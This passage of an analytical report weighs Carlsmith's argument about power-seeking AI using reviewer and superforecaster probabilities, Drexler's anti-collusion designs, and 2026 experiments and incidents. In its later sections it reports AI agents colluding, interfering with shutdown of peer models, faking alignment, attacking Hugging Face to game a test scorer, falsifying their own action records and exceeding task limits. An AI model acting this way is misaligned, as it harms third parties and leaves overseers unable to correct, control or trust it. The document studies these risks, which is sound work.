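Levinstein, who gave the premise 50%, wanted more attention to the possibility that people would give AI systems power voluntarily. He also asked about the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI, and about advantages humans might have besides intelligence. He noted that humans are not especially power-seeking.

Voluntary transfers alone don't make the disempowerment premise true, but they can make misaligned power-seeking easier. Carlsmith explains in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* that an AI can sabotage a laboratory's computer security more easily if it already does most of the security work, and can coerce people more easily if it runs the army and the police. He places scenarios on a spectrum according to how much of its power the AI received without misbehaving and how much it seized. At one extreme, the AI is confined to a high-security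 environment and has almost nothing except its own abilities.

Handing power to AI can raise or lower the probability of the premise. Handing over the army makes a later seizure easier, which raises the probability. But if people hand over everything and the AI never seeks power in unintended ways, the premise is false even though humans have lost their power. Someone who expects that outcome could give the premise a low probability and still think humanity will likely end up with no say in its future.

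Reviewers who thought the transfer of power might turn out well reflected this in their answers to the catastrophe premise. Tarsney found it plausible that, where AI systems disempower people, people should have chosen to empower those systems. Aschenbrenner gave the catastrophe premise only 50%. He argued that people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and probably win, so most successful takeovers would be by systems that people did not much mind. He imagined one that maximised economic output and neglected opera, with good results overall. He also thought an AI might have better values than ours.

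Carlsmith rejected both points. He thought in most cases people would want to stop the takeover but fail to, and he doubted that maximising economic output would still produce human welfare if an AI pursued it to extremes. The dispute also matters for the disempowerment premise. If people let an AI take over because they like the likely result, their loss of control shows little about whether they could have prevented it.

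### Multiplying six premises

Soares used numbers to illustrate the worry that a long chain of premises lowers the total probability. If people give each step a probability near 50% to look reasonably uncertain, six steps produce a total of about 1.6% and three produce 12.5%, whatever the subject. He pointed out that Carlsmith's 5% fell between these totals, and feared that it reflected the number of steps more than the evidence. He called this mistake the multi-stage fallacy, and traced the name to the statistician Nate Silver's use of such a chain to estimate Donald Trump's chances of winning a nomination.

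Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes full account of the earlier premises, but this is difficult because one cause may affect several premises. Suppose half of all futures are "careless". In these, the chance of great damage is 80%, and the chance that the damage leads to disempowerment is also 80%. In the other, "careful" half, the chances are 20% and 10%. The averages across all futures are 50% and 45%, and multiplying them gives about 23%. But the true chance of both is 33%, because most futures with great damage are careless ones. Once great damage has occurred, the chance of disempowerment rises from 45% to 66%.

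Carlsmith answered that some claims do need many separate things to happen. To estimate the chance that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, you should multiply the probabilities and get a tiny number. An argument should be divided into steps that are really separate, and any cause they share should become its own premise. He suggested that the main shared causes here might be a fast or concentrated takeoff and general incompetence in society. A concentrated takeoff comes close to the assumption that his argument leaves out. If it is what connects damage to disempowerment, high probabilities for the disempowerment premise implicitly depend on some system getting far ahead.

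Soares also objected that Carlsmith had described catastrophe as a chain of steps, so that humanity survives if any one of them fails. He described survival as a chain instead. Perhaps humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers work on it seriously and competently. If these conditions have chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if not all three conditions were met. If they had a 30% chance of doing so, for example, the total chance of survival would be about 46%.

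Lifland made a related objection, that people need to reach a state in which no one will deploy an AI system that disempowers humanity, which is harder than surviving any particular system. He compared this to strategy board games, in which players often aim for positions from which they can be fairly sure of winning. He thought Carlsmith's premises led reviewers to picture one system or set of systems and so to underestimate how many people might build another. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state was important, but thought estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other factors, including human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI.

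Lifland's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%, his stated total, though he put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by any route at 35–40%. Kokotajlo's multiply to about 44%, while his direct estimate was 65%. The fallacy may explain some of that gap, but his higher estimate could also include catastrophes that do not fit the six premises.

### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, repeated the exercise with superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy funded the work with a $231,000 contract. Twenty-one superforecasters answered the questions individually in September 2022. Good Judgment classed ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts.

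Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the superforecasters could work as a team, challenge one another and change their answers. Other superforecasters added their own forecasts. In May 2023 the company reopened the questions for a final round and took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

| Premise | Working alone, September 2022 | Final median, May 2023 | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
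| People can build APS systems | 67.5% | 80% | 65% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 50% | 58% | 40% |
| Damage | 30% | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 95% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. They thought that people would probably be able to build dangerous systems and have reasons to do so, but that these systems would probably not do great damage, and that people would almost certainly keep or regain control if the systems did. Multiplying their final medians for damage and disempowerment gives 1.25%, far below the reviewers' 20%.

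The first-round answers on disempowerment ranged from zero to 70%. AI experts and non-experts gave similar medians, 13.5% and 10%, but they differed more on damage, where the experts' median was 13.5% and the non-experts' was 40%. The final median for disempowerment was much lower, but discussion alone may not explain the fall, because different people took part in the final round.

The final overall estimate of 1% is about five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying the final medians. These figures don't have to match, since the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the next. The gap could also come from the multi-stage fallacy, and Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether their direct estimates differed from the product of the probabilities they gave the premises.

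They also answered a broader question. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would exist by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it did, loss of control over it would drive humanity extinct or drastically reduce humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than double their estimate for Carlsmith's argument. The broader question has a much later deadline, and an outcome can count without meeting each of his premises.

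The 2070 deadline matters particularly for slow loss of control. Carlsmith's wording requires the technology to arrive, do great damage and permanently disempower nearly everyone by then. If people deployed the first dangerous systems in 2055 and lost their influence over the next 40 years, the disempowerment premise would be false. A forecaster who thought this scenario very likely could reasonably give the premise 5%.

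Carlsmith lowered his own estimate, but not by much. He had not found the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive, and their record on long-term questions is less proven. He had also expected many thoughtful people to see less risk than he did. He thought that whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe was partly an ethical question, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters. But he acknowledged that successful forecasters may be better at weighing considerations in ways their written arguments might not show.

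### Other forecasts of AI catastrophe

Most forecasters outside this exercise answered different questions, so their figures do not test the disempowerment premise directly. The nearest equivalent comes from Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose members mostly had good records on public forecasting sites. Most had at least read Carlsmith's report, and the group discussed it section by section. Almost all gave at least a 5% chance to AI disempowering humanity by 2070. That is an overall probability, so it should be compared with the reviewers' totals, not with their 50% for disempowerment. Samotsvety says that recruiting some members through social connections tilted it towards effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common.

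In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humans within a five-year period by 2100, and a 0.38% chance that it would reduce the population below 5,000. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. Dividing these medians gives a rough estimate of how likely each group thought near-extinction would be after an AI disaster of that size, about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. Neither question would count an AI that took control without killing many people.

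The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These early results give no strong reason to trust one group over the other, but skill on questions that resolve within three years may not carry over to questions about 2070 or 2100. One participant also complained that there was hardly any arguing in his part of the tournament, so the remaining gap between the groups' forecasts may not show that discussion fails to change minds.

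The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Concerned participants thought they would learn most from developments in alignment research. Sceptics wanted to know whether people would develop more lethal technologies and whether AI systems would demonstrate harmful power-seeking. Such a demonstration would bear directly on Carlsmith's damage premise, and it might persuade the sceptics without changing the concerned group's views much.

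The two groups disagreed less when they considered longer periods, so some of their disagreement was about how soon a disaster might come. Carlsmith's 2070 deadline may also exaggerate differences of this kind, because the probabilities combine doubts about timing with doubts about whether humans would ever lose control.

### Small groups and old answers

Twelve reviewers are too few for the median to be stable. Without Thorstad and the computer scientist, the median for disempowerment would have been 64% instead of 50%. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and some of them worked on AI risk professionally. People who doubt that the subject deserves attention may be less willing to read a long report about it. The superforecasters came from a different pool and gave very different probabilities, which suggests that the results depend heavily on who is asked.

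All the answers in the two tables date from July 2023 or earlier (2021 for Aschenbrenner), so they don't reflect how AI systems have behaved since then or how companies and governments have responded.

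## Whether AI systems would act together and whether humans would correct them in time

When the reviewers gave their probabilities for disempowerment, they had very little evidence of how large groups of AI systems behave, but there is more now. Researchers have tested whether AI systems collude, meaning that some cooperate, often secretly, at the expense of others. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) joined an attack on a real company when they should have been working separately on a test. This evidence bears on two claims behind several of the weaker arguments: that many AI systems would work against people instead of keeping one another in check, and that people would not correct them in time.

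### Setting AI systems to check one another

Copies of the same AI model come from the same training, so they tend to share goals and information. If one copy would gain by deceiving people, the others probably would too. Systems with different goals have less reason to cooperate, and people could reward them for exposing one another.

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get reliable help from highly intelligent systems they did not trust by dividing work among several of them. His 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes how an organisation might do this. Several systems propose competing plans, and others look for flaws in them. People choose a plan, specialised agents carry it out in small steps, and further systems monitor the results. Whether the systems could collude against the people in charge depends on how people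 set up the group.

| Feature of the group | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems that must take part | It is small | It is large |
| Effect of a refusal | The others can go ahead anyway | The plan fails |
| Histories and goals | They are similar | They differ or conflict |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Information passes through a few limited channels |
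| Decisions | Systems deal with one another repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decision is a one-off and systems see little |
| Knowledge of the situation | All the systems have it, and know that the others do | Systems lack important facts |

Drexler thinks developers have ordinary practical reasons to choose the conditions in the last column. For example, different systems produce a wider range of proposals, and independent critics catch more mistakes.

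Independence matters more than the number of critics. If ten critics each have a 20% chance of exposing a deceptive plan and decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If they are copies that always make the same decision, the chance is still 20%.

The usual objection is that systems much more intelligent than people would see that they could all do better by cooperating. They would also predict one another well enough to trust that the rest would cooperate, while people, who could not predict them, would be left out of the agreement.

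How much the systems would need to trust one another depends on the rewards. Imagine 20 systems that can carry out a plan against people only if all of them keep quiet. Success is worth 10 to each system. A system that reports the plan gets 1, and one that keeps quiet gets nothing if any other system reports. If a system thinks each of the other 19 has an independent 90% chance of keeping quiet, silence is worth 10 × 0.9^19, or about 1.35, so it keeps quiet. If it thinks the chance is 85%, silence is worth about 0.46, so it reports. Doubling the reward for reporting would make it report even at 90%.

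The objection is, in effect, that highly intelligent systems would be almost certain of how the others would act. Drexler proposes withholding the information they would need to become that certain. Nobody can yet test the objection or the proposal on systems far more intelligent than people.

Commercial pressure may also discourage developers from adopting Drexler's design. Epoch AI, a research organisation, expects developers to make more use of groups of agents, because dividing a long task among them saves time. The agents will often need to coordinate, and they perform better when they can share what they have learned, so developers may not want to limit communication as strictly as he recommends.

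Preventing collusion would not be enough to keep people in control, either, as in Carlsmith's example of rival systems that maximise clicks.

### Experiments on collusion

In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents competed to sell goods they had bought at the same wholesale price. Each tried to maximise its own profit. When the researchers gave them a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

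*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would accept an offer to collude when they were free to refuse. The agents played either a bluffing card game or a game in which players gather apples and clean a shared river. One agent was offered a private channel or a secret strategic hint and told explicitly that it was unfair to the other players. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, who could also accept or refuse.

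Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Removing the instruction to maximise points made no difference to the eight models with publicly available weights, though GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%. But the results for four commercial models show that agreeing to collude did not always lead to an alliance.

| Model making the first choice | Accepted the private channel | Formed an alliance | Accepted the secret hint | Formed an alliance |
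|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 23% | 100% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually chose Claude as their partner, and Claude always refused. Including one model that refuses can therefore prevent many alliances, as Drexler would expect, although Gemini avoided Claude's refusal by choosing GPT-4.1.

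The refusals also depended on how Zeng and Rudzicz described the tools. When the descriptions were neutral, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, the other model that had always refused, accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. An agent that accepts a neutrally described channel has not necessarily agreed to cheat, so this is weaker evidence of willingness to collude than the ten models' acceptance of a tool they knew was unfair.

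Both of these experiments put agents in competition. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) instead gave teams of agents a shared goal, such as assigning software tasks or arranging patient transfers between hospitals. They gave two of the agents a private channel and measured whether the pair gained an advantage over the rest of the team. Pairs gained at least some advantage in 11 of 19 models without being told to collude, and in 15 when told to maximise their joint reward.

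The figure of 11 is weak evidence that the private channel gave an advantage. If the channel made no difference and results varied randomly, about half of the models would show some advantage, and there would be about a one-in-three chance that 11 or more of the 19 did. The private channel also gave the pair more chances to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues could not fully separate that effect from the effect of secrecy. They sometimes saw what they call "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but then usually acted as they should. Checking the private messages and verifying agents' claims both reduced collusion significantly.

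Copies of a model do not always take the same side. Anthropic asked three copies to convert a piece of software into another programming language, but secretly assigned each a different language. With every model tested, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged one another's work. Over 120 trials for each model, most of those with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one copy forcing the others out or never reached a settlement, while 98% of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Anthropic also found that copies in a repeated game all chose the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

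Shared training makes copies behave alike, but they can still fight if they have different tasks. The truces in some trials suggest that newer models may be better at ending such conflicts, which would weaken one of the checks sceptics rely on. In many of the trials that ended peacefully, though, the agents also undid the damage and asked a human to step in.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested something close to collusion against human oversight, the kind of collusion that matters most here. All the models it evaluated, eight in its main list, acted to protect another model without being asked. They made deliberate errors, interfered with shutdown procedures, pretended to be aligned or copied the other model out of its developer's control. According to Fortune (2026), the University of California researchers suggested that the cause might be imitation of human loyalty in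 the training data, a general aversion to harming other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity".

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether five models favour their own model family in seven situations where one agent could help or comfort another. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured their own family, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse than other models. In one situation, Claude shared resources 51% of the time with a GPT model labelled as Claude, but only 15% of the time with another Claude labelled as GPT.

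If a label has that much influence, people could weaken the preference by hiding labels, but a misaligned system could also exploit it with a false one. Cassel and colleagues say that nobody has yet linked this kind of concern to collusion in current models. They did find that Claude favoured its own family when it monitored other agents, the situation that most resembles one AI checking another, but the gap disappeared when they repeated the test.

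### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started a round of tests in which tens of thousands of agents each had to break into a piece of software. OpenAI intended every agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. Some looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

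METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them honestly, so they attacked Hugging Face in the hope of finding clues about how to fool it. OpenAI had not included that check.

Besides sharing tips, the agents developed rules for managing shared equipment, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point worked on something that originated with this coordinator. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing the test but would give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and sometimes pressured them heavily. These agents resemble the system in the earlier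 calculation about the decision to strike, which has less reason to avoid a gamble when it has little to gain from carrying on.

The attack is the best evidence so far that many AI agents can cooperate, without being told to, on something their developer would have forbidden. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. METR found that they recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task. The attack required no long deception, so Aschenbrenner's doubt that many systems would deceive people for years and then fail in a similar way does not apply to it. The agents had the same problem, met on the same message board and reached the same conclusion within hours.

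But the 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of those OpenAI had launched. METR's analysis covers only agents that used the board, and they were often those with impossible tasks, so its figures do not show how the average agent would have behaved. The circumstances also suited collusion by Drexler's criteria, because the agents had similar training and the same objective, they could write to one another freely, and the attack could go ahead without those who declined. The incident therefore did not test his proposal, which would use different systems with conflicting roles. It does show that limits on communication can fail, because these agents found a channel that OpenAI did not know it had given them.

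Why the agents helped one another is still disputed. METR found a general inclination to help "peers". Cassel and colleagues point out that the agents may instead have regarded the whole group as a larger self. Other commentators suggest that they followed a kind of advance commitment to cooperate, or that training in groups had taught them to. These explanations have different implications for future systems. If the agents cooperated because they shared a task, giving them different tasks should make them compete, as it did in Anthropic's experiment. If they cooperated because they were the same kind of model, using several kinds should reduce cooperation. And if they were generally inclined to be helpful, people might be able to direct that inclination towards humans as well.

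### Whether the agents had lasting goals

Gradual accounts of AI takeover, such as Christiano's, involve systems that want influence for its own sake and keep wanting it after their current work is done. METR's findings do not show that these agents wanted influence in this way. As far as METR could tell, they wanted to pass a test, and they wanted to alter the records of their own actions only for that purpose. In the cases METR saw where the agents explained why they wanted to alter the records, they always meant to trick the automatic scorer, not people.

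This is better evidence than an agent's public statements would be, because METR had about 1,300 records that included the agents' private reasoning, which the agents seemed to assume the scorer would not read. But the written reasoning may be incomplete, and METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. It also could not test the unreleased model that was mainly responsible, because it had no access to it.

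The episode suggests that a group might pursue a goal for longer than any of its members. The agent that started the board passed its unfinished work to another agent with the same task, which became the main coordinator. New arrivals could read the messages and take up the project. When a large batch of agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, activity fell sharply. The project seems to have depended on a steady supply of agents with the same problem. A company that runs thousands of agents on similar work every day would provide that supply, so a project might persist even if no individual agent had long-term goals. Such a project would still be very different from a group of agents seeking control of society.

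Other tests in 2026 also found agents doing things nobody had asked them to do. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes results from the UK AI Security Institute. With OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

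Both cases involved tests of hacking ability. Like the July attack, they show agents exceeding the limits of a task. This is a form of unintended power-seeking if it gains the agents access or resources. The cases provide little evidence about how an agent doing ordinary office work would behave, and none about whether it would seek power after finishing.

### Warnings and what people do with them

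Ben Garfinkel, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, has argued that gradual progress in AI would give people warnings. Kinds of misbehaviour that would be catastrophic in a very capable system should appear first in weaker systems, while people can still learn from them. On this view, gradual progress makes correction much more likely, even if the first attempts at alignment fail.

The events of July fit this prediction quite well. Agents that could not have taken over the world misbehaved in a serious, public and embarrassing way. They harmed a company but are not reported to have killed anyone. OpenAI gave outside investigators more than a thousand unedited records and let them publish their main findings. Before this, people could only speculate about whether large groups of agents would organise themselves against their developer's wishes.

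But the warning came late. According to METR, OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May, two months before the attack. Hugging Face, the victim, cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) says OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face stopped the attack.

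The warning was also unusually easy to read, because the agents left tens of thousands of messages and did not try to hide from people. A system waiting for a chance to act, as in the classical argument, might give no such warning.

People could also lose the evidence they rely on. In at least 96 of the records METR studied, about 7%, an agent had successfully falsified part of the record of its actions. All the cases METR found were small trials, but it could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been testing when the attack began. Christiano expected that people would come to need AI to monitor AI, and these investigators already needed it.

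Carlsmith worries that after a warning shot, people may fix the visible behaviour but not its cause. METR's investigation could not settle this, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. METR had earlier called for investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI, while The Decoder reports that METR thought a full investigation of that kind could take weeks or months.

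*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports another failure on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. This supports Carlsmith's worry, since OpenAI had already had two months to strengthen its controls. The incident was much smaller than the first, though, and OpenAI stopped the affected run. That is consistent with people getting better at containing such failures, but two incidents are far too few to show a trend.

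The UK institute's figures are a little more worrying. If developers were correcting the underlying problem, newer models should exceed their limits less often, but GPT-6 Astra did so more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Greater ability might explain part of the difference, because a system cannot complete an attack that is too difficult for it, but that would still mean capability was growing faster than restraint.

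### The response from companies and governments

Some of the responses delayed OpenAI's own work. Axios (August 2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. After the incident in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved giving them tools. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned because the model did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in tests.

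Giving up a release costs a company money and lets its competitors catch up, so OpenAI's decision to do so is evidence against the view that commercial pressure always wins. Carlsmith's more optimistic reviewers expected this sort of reaction. Soares had predicted that people would explain away an AI failure, which OpenAI did not do. But the pauses were temporary, and the company chose when each would end. It also began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it considered its most dangerous model for hacking, on 3 September, about seven weeks after the attack.

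Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more general slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026) reported that Anthropic committed to the first step and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. The other two steps require other companies and governments to act.

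On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. NDTV Profit (September 2026), in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps*, reported that the accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, reported that he also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

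Drexler's table also applies to this accord, since the companies have to cooperate and any of them could gain by breaking its promise. If each of the six independently had a 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all would is 0.9^6, or about 53%. More than six companies may matter, because developers in other countries did not sign. Auditors would help by letting each company see whether the others were keeping their promises, as long as a company that broke its promise could not choose what its auditor saw.

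## What each weaker premise costs the argument

Once a misaligned AI system can overpower everyone, it no longer matters whether companies keep promises like those in the White House accord, but such promises may matter a great deal if no system ever gets that far ahead. An argument that drops the premise of a decisive advantage therefore replaces one strong assumption about power with several claims about how AI systems, companies and governments would behave. The new argument applies to more possible futures, but it gives less reason to expect a catastrophe in any one of them.

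| Version | What it drops | What it must add | Outcome it reaches | Most exposed added claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power-seeking | One system that can dominate the world | Many misaligned systems whose gains add up, and people who fail to correct them | Permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | People could not regain control even after a very costly failure |
| Influence-seeking systems | A sudden victory by one system | Systems that gain influence through useful work and later fail together | A collapse that leaves AI systems in control, or leaders whose orders have no effect | The failures would be strongly correlated |
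| Gradual disempowerment | Any attempt at a takeover, and even misaligned AI | Institutions that neglect people they no longer need | Humans lose their influence, possibly while getting richer | Competition would defeat reform almost everywhere |
| Human allies | An AI that can win by itself | People who give the AI decisive help | Rule by AI, or by a few people with AI | The allies would lose control of the AI after the victory |
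| Weakened humanity | An advantage over humanity at full strength | A shock that harms people much more than AI, and no recovery | Anything from mass death to permanent disempowerment | AI systems could keep running after the shock |

Researchers can test some of the claims in the last column on machines, such as whether groups of AI systems fail together and whether robots can maintain a power station. But experiments on AI systems can't show whether voters would demand reform, whether rival countries would undermine it, or whether a general could still dismiss the AI that helped him win.

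### The total risk with and without the premise

Let A be the event that a misaligned system gains a decisive advantage, and C the event that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probability of a decisive capability advantage is 20%, and that catastrophe follows in 90% of futures with such an advantage and 15% of futures without one. The total probability of catastrophe is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 30%, with 18 percentage points coming from futures with an advantage and 12 from futures without one.

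If someone proved that no misaligned system could ever gain a decisive advantage, P(A) would fall to zero and the total risk would halve to 15%. This result depends heavily on the 15% figure.

| Chance of catastrophe without an advantage | Points from futures with an advantage | Points from futures without one | Total risk | Total risk if the premise is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 0.8 | 18.8% | 1% |
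| 15% | 18 | 12 | 30% | 15% |
| 40% | 18 | 32 | 50% | 40% |

If the chance of catastrophe without a decisive advantage is 1%, sceptics who refute the premise that AI will gain one would lower the estimated risk by about 95%. If that chance is 40%, they would lower it by only a fifth. Two people can therefore agree on how likely a decisive advantage is and still disagree about whether the question matters.

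Someone can stop relying on the premise without believing it is false. Carlsmith's 40% for the disempowerment premise, for example, includes futures with a decisive advantage and is conditional on AI having already done enormous damage, so it can't simply replace the 15% here.

The calculation also assumes that the 15% stays the same when P(A) falls to zero, but the reason for rejecting the premise may change that figure. If no system gains a decisive advantage because AI progress stalls well below human ability, most of the other routes become less likely too, and the 15% might fall to 2%. If no system gets ahead because a hundred companies build equally powerful systems in the same year, there is no reason to lower the 15%, and someone who worries about competition might raise it.

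### From nearly certain to probable

In the classical argument, an AI with goals incompatible with human survival very probably causes disaster because nobody can stop it. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Yudkowsky and Soares think that humans would lose control of superhuman AI by default. The calculation therefore uses a 90% probability that bad goals lead to disaster in futures where AI has a decisive advantage.

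Without a decisive capability advantage, a proponent of the argument has to explain why a conflict would end in disaster rather than in a stalemate or a bargain. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) offers several reasons to expect conflict. One is that each company will want AI workers that promote its success at the expense of other companies. Another is that AI systems and people will compete for scarce resources, including the energy that computers need.

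In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc replied that conflict does not entail destruction. Countries make long-term plans, favour their own citizens and often come into conflict with other people, but these facts alone would not convince anyone that countries will destroy humanity. For that, we would want a specific mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and leaders willing to use them. Like Thorstad, Svarc pointed out that instrumental convergence leaves open how much power an agent would seek.

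In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted the general point but saw differences between AI and countries. Peace between countries relies partly on deterrence, which works only if each side can seriously hurt the other, and people may be unable to deter vastly more powerful AI systems. This answer brings back much of the premise that the weaker versions drop. It still works if many AI systems are collectively far stronger than humanity and act together, but then the defender has to show that they would act together.

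Their other answer is that even countries might cause an extinction-level catastrophe over the next few thousand years. If the risk is a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe is about 5% over 50 years and about 63% over 1,000. A long enough period can thus make up for a lack of overwhelming strength. But people who survived the first few centuries would probably have learned something, and if the risk fell fast enough, it might never add up to much.

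Cappelen and colleagues suggest another way to strengthen the link. People might keep replacing AI systems with newer models, take the proceeds of their work and frustrate most of their goals, which would give the systems more reason to resist. The estimate then multiplies three probabilities: that an AI seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that both together lead to catastrophe. If these were 50%, 40% and 30%, the result would be 6%. Cappelen and colleagues say they only need this reasoning to lower the probability of alignment by a few percentage points. That aim is reasonable but much more modest than showing that disaster is the default.

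### Questions that capability tests cannot answer

Defenders of the classical argument can point to progress in AI as evidence, since each new ability makes it somewhat more plausible that a system will one day be able to overpower everyone. The same progress provides much less evidence about the weaker versions. A test might show that AI can do an accountant's job, but not whether a government would keep paying pensions to millions of unemployed accountants.

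The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides large-scale risks to society into decisive and accumulative ones. Under accumulative risks, it lists the concentration of power, mass unemployment, the loss of reliable shared knowledge, the locking in of particular values, and "enfeeblement". Economists, historians and political scientists have long studied most of these subjects without reaching agreement, so an argument that relies on them is open to the same disputes.

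Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk is an example. She compares it to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may cross a dangerous threshold. To use the comparison, researchers need to know where the threshold is. She thinks finding it would take risk assessments, historical comparisons, experts from different fields and regular updates as society changes, and she leaves the question to other research. Climate scientists can measure the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, but researchers have no agreed unit for how fragile a society has become.

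Whether people would respond to a warning is just as hard to measure. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues discuss what could make an accident lead to a ban on more powerful AI. The accident would have to be large and clearly the responsibility of AI, with no easy technical fix. AI was fairly clearly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but people could blame part of it on a badly designed test.

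Disasters have ended some technologies but not others. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. Air pollution kills roughly seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet no country has banned cars in response. This may be partly because airships had few users, while billions of people depend on vehicles and fuel. If so, a ban on AI would be easiest before people came to depend on it, when the evidence of danger would also be weakest.

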